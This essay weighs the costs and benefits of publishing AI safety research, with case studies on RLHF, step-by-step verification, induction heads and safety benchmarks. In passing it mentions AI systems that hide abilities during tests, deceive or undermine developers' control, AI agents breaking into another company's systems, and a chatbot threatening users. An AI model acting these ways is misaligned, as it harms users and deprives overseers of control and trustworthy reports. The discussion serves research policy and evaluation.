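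Such openness would be reckless without several protections, which *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out. The two governments would need a way to check how each other's computers were being used without relying on trust. They would also have to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by other countries. Nobody could look at the weights directly. The research data centres could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and every byte would go into a public log. Copying a terabyte at that rate would take nearly twelve days.

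New algorithms are harder to protect because people can memorise them. The plan compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements and gives a rough guess of how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under each.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Estimated share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with redacted reports for others | 47% |
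| Algorithmic security | People on site who can't leave or send information out | 14% |

If these guesses are about right, filtering the research prevents surprisingly little leakage, because researchers carry the ideas in their heads when they leave work. Preventing most leaks would also require keeping the researchers from leaving. But the people who wrote the plan say they aren't security experts, and the figures don't show how quickly the ideas would leak. If filtering delayed a leak by two years, it could be well worth doing even if the ideas eventually got out.

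Their main answer to leaks is to limit the discovery of new algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, puts buying time before transparency in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. The order matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes precautions only if it is far enough ahead, so if openness brought all the teams level, none would take them. An enforceable agreement would prevent this by taking the choice of precautions away from the teams.

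Openness could also reduce the incentive to race. Companies now have a reason to look for methods that would make their models' reasoning unreadable, since a competitor might find such a method first and pull ahead. They would gain much less from developing one if every competitor could copy it immediately. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because it treats each team's capability as fixed.

The plan acknowledges that total transparency might encourage "safety theater". A company that couldn't hide an embarrassing test result might not run the test. The plan also expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch. Cotra calls the plan "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditing instead.

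These points only weakly support publishing more safety research today. Plan A would make research public while governments limited how fast anyone could use it. A researcher who posts a paper now has no such protection, and could consistently support Plan A while keeping the paper private until something like the plan is in place.

### Whether people will use what they learn

The case for publishing assumes that later decision-makers will understand the evidence and be willing to act on it. Westover (2026) gives reasons to doubt both in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which criticises a popular proposal to make companies convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated arguments.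 Under heavy pressure to keep going, they would probably approve models they should have stopped, and the companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

In the regulator's case, this would be worse than having no information. Suppose pressure leads the regulator to approve any model that comes with a safety report, whatever the report contains. Approval is then worth −5 on average, when an ignorant regulator would have refused and got 0. If the regulator uses a perfect test properly with probability *u*, and otherwise approves everything, the test is worth

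7*u* − 5(1 − *u*) = 12*u* − 5.

That is positive only if *u* is above about 42%. If the paper also helps a rival do 3 units of harm, *u* has to be above two-thirds. A regulator who ignored the test and kept refusing would be no worse off for having it. So the danger comes more from people who use weak evidence as an excuse to go ahead than from people who don't read it.

Companies also don't always use the protections they have. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often failed to deploy safeguards on the models they use internally. Staff may know about a danger without being able to do much about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it.

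Westover believes there is already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed isn't safe, citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. If that is right, another paper showing that AI is dangerous may not change much. Westover would rather have governments restrict AI research now than wait for a mature science of risk assessment, just as a driver heading for a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to try the brakes.

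This is too pessimistic about evidence in one respect. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests came out badly, despite the commercial pressure. Public evidence can also help people act together in a way that private evidence can't. A company that privately knows its models are dangerous may keep going because it expects its competitors to. If companies and governments have all seen the same evidence, and know that the others have seen it, they have a basis for an agreement.

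More research won't remove the pressure to keep going, but it might help with Westover's other problem by showing auditors what a convincing safety case would look like. Westover wants people to develop that science. Auditors in several countries would need to use the same methods, and outside experts would need to find flaws in those methods before anyone relied on them. Both would be very hard to arrange in secret.

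## The case for deciding paper by paper

An auditor's test for deception has to be public for outside experts to find its flaws. But publishing a training method that makes a model more honest and also much better at programming could speed up AI capabilities. People who prefer to decide paper by paper think safety results vary too much, even within one team's work, for either publishing or withholding to be the right default. They might post the test online and show the training method only to a few colleagues. To do this, they need a way to tell in advance which papers are dangerous.

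### Which technology comes first

Most proposals for sorting papers are based on *differential technological development*, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop feasible and profitable technologies, but thought people could influence the order in which they arrive. A country that has a vaccine before somebody releases an engineered virus is much better off than one that gets the vaccine two years later, although both end up with the same technologies.

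In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three kinds of technology worth speeding up. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, as a method for training AI systems to be honest would. The second protects people from a dangerous technology, as would software that finds security flaws before an AI system can exploit them. The third replaces a more dangerous technology, as a program that only designs drugs might replace a general AI system.

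By this standard, a paper can speed up dangerous AI and still be worth publishing, as long as it brings the necessary safety methods forward by more. The standard doesn't include a way to estimate the two effects.

### Measuring both effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that safety researchers measure how their method affects a model's general abilities and report this alongside the safety gain. They favour work that improves the balance between safety and general abilities, and the most cautious researchers would look for methods that leave general abilities almost unchanged.

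Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. They plotted how accurately various models labelled photographs against how well the same models noticed unfamiliar ones. The more accurate models were generally better at noticing, so a researcher could raise this safety score by building a more accurate model. But researchers could also raise it with little change in accuracy.

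Two hypothetical methods show why this matters. Suppose a safety test measures how reliably a model flags questions it can't answer, and ordinary models gain 12 points on it for every 10 they gain on a test of general ability. One method, Coach, has experts correct the model's reasoning, so that it answers more questions correctly and is also better at flagging those it can't answer. The other, Gauge, only trains the model to give confidence levels that match how often it is right.

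| Model | General ability | Safety score | Safety score of an ordinary model with that ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| With Coach | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| With Gauge | 60 | 58 | 50 |

Coach has the higher safety score, but an ordinary model with the same general ability would also have scored 62. Coach therefore adds no safety beyond what normal progress would have brought, while Gauge adds 8 points. These two methods are invented, but researchers have found that scores on many real safety tests also rise with general ability.

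Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar distinction within research on truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging its own confidence better, or by being more honest about what it believes. Knowing more facts is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are also wary of training models on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest training on lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

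Some researchers object that certain safety problems appear only in more capable models, so studying them requires advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that existing models pose plenty of neglected problems, and that other people will build the stronger models anyway. Researchers inside leading companies will probably find this answer more satisfying than outsiders will, since outsiders often can't use the strongest models.

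Reporting both effects takes little effort and would expose papers like the one on Coach. But it measures only the capabilities externality, not the counterfactual acceleration. It also misses the commercial effect that worries Nielsen. A hospital might buy a model trained with Gauge, for example, because the model can indicate when an answer is uncertain. The scores also describe a method's effect on one model, while a reader may use an idea from the paper for something else.

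### Who can use the result

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, focus on the readers instead. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Other teams then published similar models. They defended this with arguments from software security, saying that criminals could build such a model anyway and that defenders need to understand an attack to stop it.

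Shevlane and Dafoe think this may be true of some research but not all, depending on several factors. One is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the paper, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If they would, publishing does little harm.

Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do, because otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This is a good way to choose a rule for a field, and it would help with the unilateralist's curse. But it leaves out the effect of one team's choice, which may be very small if the other groups publish anyway.

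The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and they may need money, computers or skills that it doesn't supply. Sometimes they can use defensive research to attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

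The same questions apply to defenders. A large social media company with many AI researchers may already know what the paper would tell it, in which case publishing does little to help its defence. A warning is also redundant if the danger is obvious. It is more useful if there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, or if it gets many more people working on a solution.

All of this helps only if a defence exists and is practical to adopt. Shevlane and Dafoe reject software security's disclosure rules as a model for AI mainly because software is unusually easy to defend. The table compares some of their examples.

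| What somebody might publish | Defence | How the defence reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up master keys | Owners change their locks, building by building |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | Nothing adequate against a nuclear bomb | – |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Not trusting voices, or screening calls | Everyone changes their habits, or somebody monitors their calls |

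The master key and voice cases are both real. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published the master key method, and locksmiths called this irresponsible. Each side was following the custom of its own trade. In the voice case, criminals had already phoned a company imitating a chief executive's voice. AI is often used to exploit ordinary social habits, such as recognising people by voice, that nobody can patch.

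Detectors are a common but limited answer. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, which writes fake news articles, partly to learn how to detect them. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can filter their own output this way, which is a reason not to give the detector to everyone.

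Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

### When the harm is faster AI

The framework covers deliberate misuse, so it needs some changes to address the worry that a paper will speed up AI in general. Here the people using the research are engineers at AI companies who mean no harm, rather than attackers. They read research as part of their job, have a lot of computing power and can test an idea within days, so they can use almost anything a safety team publishes. They are also the people most likely to have discovered the same things on their own.

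Suppose the leading company would discover a method in three months and a company further back would need 18. Publishing the method today saves the leader at most three months and the follower up to 18. The follower's larger gain may not matter much if the danger comes from whoever first builds a very powerful system. It matters a lot more if the danger grows with the number of companies able to build one, or if the leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

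Defence changes even more, because a bank can try to detect imitated voices but nobody can detect or patch the early arrival of stronger AI. The main protection is the safety result itself, and the same company would use it both to control a model and to build a better one. A researcher therefore can't favour defenders simply by choosing who receives the paper, and has to choose between results instead. This makes Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements more useful here than they would be against fraud.

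### Interpretability

Interpretability papers are hard to judge because they usually explain a model without changing its scores, but understanding how one network works could still give somebody an idea for a better one. By early 2023, two capabilities papers had drawn on Anthropic's study of *induction heads*, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Better interpretability tools could also save developers trial and error by showing them whether a model has learned a concept.

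*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the broader claim that long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when predicting the next one, has led to numerous fundamental improvements. Much of that study was informal analysis mixed with experiment, so it is good evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but weaker evidence that safety teams' papers help people do so.

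The case for publishing is that alignment is probably too hard for a small group working in private. Newcomers need papers to learn from, and outsiders need published work to get jobs and grants. Publication may also attract academics who would otherwise work on capabilities. Interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. One supporter of openness would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years' time if every developer got tools to look inside a model.

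Supporters can also point out that by 2023 interpretability research had done little to advance capabilities. Changes that made networks easier to understand often made them perform worse. But interpretability may have contributed little only because its tools were poor. A few papers probably do most of the good and most of the harm, so a team that has published five minor results without trouble has learned little about what a major one would do.

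Some interpretability researchers therefore recommend sorting the work by how much it could help capabilities. They would widely publish another example of a known mechanism, since it carries very little risk. Methods that only detect whether a model represents some piece of information also seem fairly safe. A basic insight into how networks compute might suggest a new design or training method, so they recommend first showing it to a few trusted people and organisations. They advise anyone who is unsure to ask a more experienced colleague, but say beginners shouldn't worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to be dangerous.

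This advice is sensible, but it puts the tightest limits on the insights that safety research needs most. Other interpretability researchers think teams should consider the danger when choosing a project, and should usually pick a different one if its results are likely to be too dangerous to publish. Researchers can't always predict their results, though, which makes this harder to do.

### Delay, part release and private circulation

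A team unsure whether a result is safe to publish can release it late, release only part of it, or show it only to some people. Delay works best when a fix is coming and few people can reproduce the result in the meantime. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, but many people were able to reproduce the model. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a criminal could easily do the same.

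Withholding different parts of a result affects different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code helps less skilled readers most, because experts can often rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. The scientific insight helps highly skilled people who were close to reaching it themselves. A researcher who fears amateur criminals should therefore consider publishing the finding without the code. Withholding the code does little to prevent acceleration, because a leading company can write its own and may lack only the insight.

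A team can also publish a finding but withhold the method. For example, it could report that a model hides its abilities during tests without explaining how to make it do so. Readers then have a warning but can't check it. A trusted outsider who has seen the method can confirm the finding for them, as long as the outsider is free to report what they saw.

Sharing research privately allows more criticism than keeping it secret. The Grover team did something similar for several months, requiring researchers to write to them for the larger version of the model, before eventually releasing it to everyone.

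### What outside assessors may publish

Companies like OpenAI and DeepMind decide for themselves what their safety staff can publish. Outside review could make these decisions more trustworthy. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it now lets some of them work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models.

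The agreements combine several kinds of partial release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the team's two public reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The team can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so and explain how the refusal limits their conclusions.

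Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

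So the committee may learn of a danger in an unreleased model months before the public does, if the public ever does. Sharing findings privately with people who have the authority to act limits what rivals can learn, but it works only if the committee is willing to overrule the company.

Other researchers could usefully copy the assessors' right to describe what has been redacted. A reader who knows that a report leaves out evidence about a training run can trust its conclusion less, without learning how the run worked. But the redaction rules protect confidential information, whether or not it is dangerous. OpenAI could ask assessors to remove a harmless trade secret, and the rules wouldn't cover a discovery that would help every developer build stronger models if it contained nothing confidential.

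Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. This is standard practice in software security. The delay makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system, which engineers can close, but less so for a model's tendency to deceive people, which they may not know how to remove. In that case, the delay mostly keeps users uninformed.

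Critics have focused on what the assessors can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. Limits on access matter for publication too, because assessors can't report dangers that the company doesn't let them see.

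### Can authors judge their own papers?

Deciding paper by paper is better than a fixed rule only if the people deciding are good enough at it. Suppose that of 100 safety papers, 95 do one unit of good each and five do 30 units of harm each. Publishing everything is worth 95 − 150 = −55, and withholding everything is worth 0. Now suppose the authors wrongly withhold one harmless paper in ten and recognise a fraction *c* of the harmful ones. Their decisions are worth

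85.5 − 150 × (1 − *c*).

If authors recognise three of the five harmful papers, judging each paper is worth 25.5. If they recognise only one, it is worth −34.5. They have to recognise at least 43% of the harmful papers to do better than withholding everything. If each harmful paper did only 10 units of harm, publishing everything would be worth 45, and authors would need to recognise only about one harmful paper in five to do better than that. So the case for judging each paper is strongest when harm is moderate and weakest when a single mistake could be disastrous.

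Nobody knows how large *c* is, but there are reasons to doubt it is high. Authors want credit for their work, and they choose which tests of general ability to run. Their papers also get little outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. This was a pilot with a single judge, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. But if outsiders seldom check a paper's main claim, they probably check its side effects even less often.

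Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. Such a procedure could take the decision about whether to publish away from people whose careers depend on it. Reviewers would still have to predict how readers will use a result, which may not become clear for years. Researchers studied induction heads to learn how language models work, and testing their own model's general ability would not have shown them that others would use the findings to design new models.

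### Whether rivals will do the same

A group that follows strict rules while others ignore them may lose credit, staff and funding without making the world any safer. Navaie calls this a first-mover disadvantage and wants conferences, funders and laboratories to apply the same standards to everyone. Companies have a similar worry about sharing their safety methods, because a rival can use them without sharing any of its own.

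Some safety work is worth sharing even with a rival who gives nothing back. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from the United States, China and other countries drew up in 2025, gives examples such as standards for managing risk and ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement. These give a competitor little advantage, and everyone benefits if they prevent a disaster. Airbus and Boeing share air safety information for much the same reason.

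This kind of work also does well on the other tests, since a method for checking how somebody uses their computers is unlikely to make a model smarter. Training methods that make a model more reliable and useful do badly on those tests, and companies have a commercial reason to keep them private anyway. But companies also have a commercial reason to hide embarrassing results, even when publishing them wouldn't speed up capabilities. If a company finds that its best-selling model deceives users, publishing the finding might not speed up anyone's research, but it would help competitors win customers.

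## How much safety research has advanced AI capabilities

Knowing how much earlier safety research advanced capabilities would help authors and reviewers judge new papers. The debate mostly returns to three examples, which are RLHF, a method of checking a model's reasoning step by step, and Anthropic's study of induction heads. Developers later used each of these to build stronger or more popular AI, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without them.

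### From human feedback to ChatGPT

In 2017 a paper by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) practical. The team showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of one person's time, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a rule for scoring one.

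Its lead author, Paul Christiano, explains the motive in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the deeper ways such training might fail. He wanted to get a simple version working so that people could study those failures and fix them.

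In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Even for the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

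The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it had no more knowledge than the big one. Human feedback also made the InstructGPT models slightly worse at some standard language tests until the team adjusted the training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the InstructGPT models were first trained to imitate answers that people wrote. But it showed that a cheap extra training step could make a model far more useful. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

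Christiano "would wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He also guesses that this put him among the hundred people who sped up AI the most, but not the top ten.

He gives such a low figure mainly because developers had other options. They could train a model to imitate good answers, which he thought worked nearly as well, and patch the obvious problems in cruder ways. RLHF became more valuable to companies over time, but by then more people had a reason to develop it. He also expects side effects from safety research to be a small part of AI progress in general, because few people do this research and they aren't trying to speed up progress.

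A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this very hard to believe, having argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. The critic considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano called this unreasonable until he and the critic compared definitions. The critic was counting all AI investment in 2023, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and he guessed it would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year.

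Christiano and the critic still disagreed about the total effect of releasing ChatGPT. Christiano thought that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the delay would have been eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building very powerful AI than most AI investment does. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF.

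Two comparisons give imperfect evidence of how much RLHF improved OpenAI's models. OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and then text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One user who tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between models.

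The other comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF prevents bad answers more than it improves good ones, and that bad answers matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a product. This last explanation is the most plausible, and it fits Nielsen's argument that ChatGPT would have failed if it had behaved like Tay.

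Christiano said that if nobody else had developed RLHF, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other laboratory with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. But DeepMind had described an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT came out. Sparrow wasn't independent either, though, because Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind by then.

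This is weak evidence against the claim that RLHF was inevitable, because the 2017 paper had been public for five years and researchers seldom reinvent what they can read. Publication removes most of the evidence about how soon others would have had the idea, which is why wartime physics is an unusual case.

One commenter argued to Christiano that the work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. The reply was that developing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is right, but if Christiano credits RLHF research with giving safety researchers several extra years, he also has to accept that companies gained some time from it. He accepts that they gained a few days, which would be well worth it for several years of useful safety work.

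Safety researchers may not have gained several useful years, though. Christiano thinks the most compelling argument against the work having done much good is that most of the safety methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF. He also thinks safety-minded people may have done more harm by helping to train language models than by inventing RLHF.

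All these estimates date from early 2023, and reinforcement learning has since become much more important. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this stage of training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of this training uses automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, instead of human ratings. But OpenAI's RLHF team had to build software for large-scale reinforcement learning on language models. If that gave developers a head start on the later methods, the estimate of a few days is probably too low.

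### Marking every line of the working

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about training AI to do competition mathematics. One model wrote solutions, people marked about 800,000 lines of them as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the marks. For each test problem, the first model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and the second picked the one whose steps it rated best. This method solved 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when the solutions were picked by a similar model trained only on whether final answers were right.

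The researchers presented this partly as alignment work. A model rewarded only for the right answer may reach it by reasoning nobody would endorse, whereas rewarding each step encourages reasoning that people have checked. They also pointed out that the safer method improved the model's capabilities, which they hoped would persuade others to adopt it.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Several people who worked on the earlier paper, including Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, also worked on o1. If that paper led to o1, it may have done more for capabilities than any other piece of safety research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed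 it to reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast.

Suppose safety research brought that change forward by *m* months. AI then spent *m* extra months improving at the faster rate, which at that rate is worth

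*m* × (0.689 − 0.352) / 0.689 ≈ 0.49*m*

months of progress. If reasoning models came six months early, everything after them came about three months early. That would be far more than Christiano's few days.

The evidence that *Let's Verify Step by Step* did this is weak. OpenAI has never published o1's training method in detail. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its own reasoning model, R1. It mainly rewarded correct final answers and left out step-by-step reward models, the paper's method, which had a safety argument behind it. DeepSeek's researchers had tried such reward models without success, because it was hard to define a step or check one automatically, and models learned to exploit the scoring.

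Six months before OpenAI's paper, a DeepMind team had also compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers, using easier mathematics problems. OpenAI's researchers may still have learned from their own project how much a model gains from trying a problem many times, which could have helped with o1. But this is a guess about what happened inside OpenAI, and if it is right, keeping the paper secret would have made little difference to o1.

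The timing of the acceleration is uncertain too. It appears five months before o1's release, and Ho and colleagues' method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026 that the early change was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in the rate of progress only in late 2025. Many people credit that doubling to AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply scaled up reasoning training later. If so, even one of the strongest companies in the field took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of an idea it knew worked, although o1 was on sale and DeepSeek had published a recipe.

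### Induction heads and hungry hippos

Interpretability has a better-documented case. In March 2022, Anthropic researchers published a study of induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. That December, another group published a language model design called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, and wrote that Anthropic's study had inspired some of the work. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Magdalena Wache presents H3 as a real example of interpretability research advancing capabilities, a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical.

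Almost all large language models are *transformers*, which use attention to relate every word to every earlier one. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length *n*, so lengthening a text from 1,000 words to 100,000 takes 10,000 times as much. H3 replaces most of the attention with a *state space model*, which processes the text in order and keeps a running summary. Its computation grows with *n* log *n*, so the same increase in length takes only about 170 times as much.

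State space models needed less compute than transformers but were worse at language, and the H3 group wanted to know why. They borrowed a test from Anthropic's work to check whether the models could do what an induction head does. Existing state space models did badly, so the group designed one that did well. Another design, Hyena, followed two months later and also drew on Anthropic's study.

Anthropic therefore contributed a way to diagnose a problem, and the H3 group found the solution. They probably would have found it before long without Anthropic. H3 takes its name from HiPPO, a 2020 mathematical method for summarising a sequence, so this line of research was already under way. The group also used a similar memory test that was unrelated to AI safety. Anthropic's study may have saved them some months, but it is unlikely to have saved them years.

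A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* went further, writing that papers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but none of those improvements had reached the leading models or kept working as models grew. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail this way, because simpler designs catch up once they have more computing power. Exceptions include attention and a few more modest techniques that keep very deep networks trainable.

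That verdict was reasonable in 2023, but it has held up poorly. In December of that year, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who had helped design H3, published Mamba, which combined H3's basic block with another standard component. IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with a few attention layers to reduce computation. Hyena's descendants have done best in biology, where sequences are very long. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, can read a million letters at once. Its developers kept viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because they were worried about misuse.

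So an interpretability paper contributed to designs that people now use on a large scale, though it was one of many contributions to that line of work. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea has spread further.

Another commenter complained that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities outnumbered those using it for alignment. This commenter knew of only one new alignment method, *activation addition*, which steers a model by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. Others offered as further examples a related method for making models more truthful and a way to edit facts stored in a model. The first commenter blamed Anthropic's broad approach, arguing that people who study how transformers work in general will find whatever is easiest to find, and that most of it will help capabilities. The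 commenter thought it would be safer to study only a model's values.

The best reply was that a new idea doesn't necessarily help more with an easier problem. If there are already many ways to make a model more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable way to make it safe could help a great deal. Researchers who studied only a model's values would also miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

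### What safety benchmarks measure

These cases are famous because they might have done harm, so they are a poor guide to the typical safety paper. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined a much broader sample, though of safety benchmarks rather than papers, to find out whether models that score well on them are just more capable models.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated strong models from weak ones. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used it as each model's capability score.

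Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% would mean they were reversed. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Here are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

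| Safety benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise ordinary moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resist computer-generated attempts to get round its safeguards | −28.4% |
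| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack knowledge that would help make weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is included among the safety benchmarks because researchers use it to study *scalable oversight*, or ways for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that companies can present ordinary capability improvements as safety advances, a practice known as *safetywashing*.

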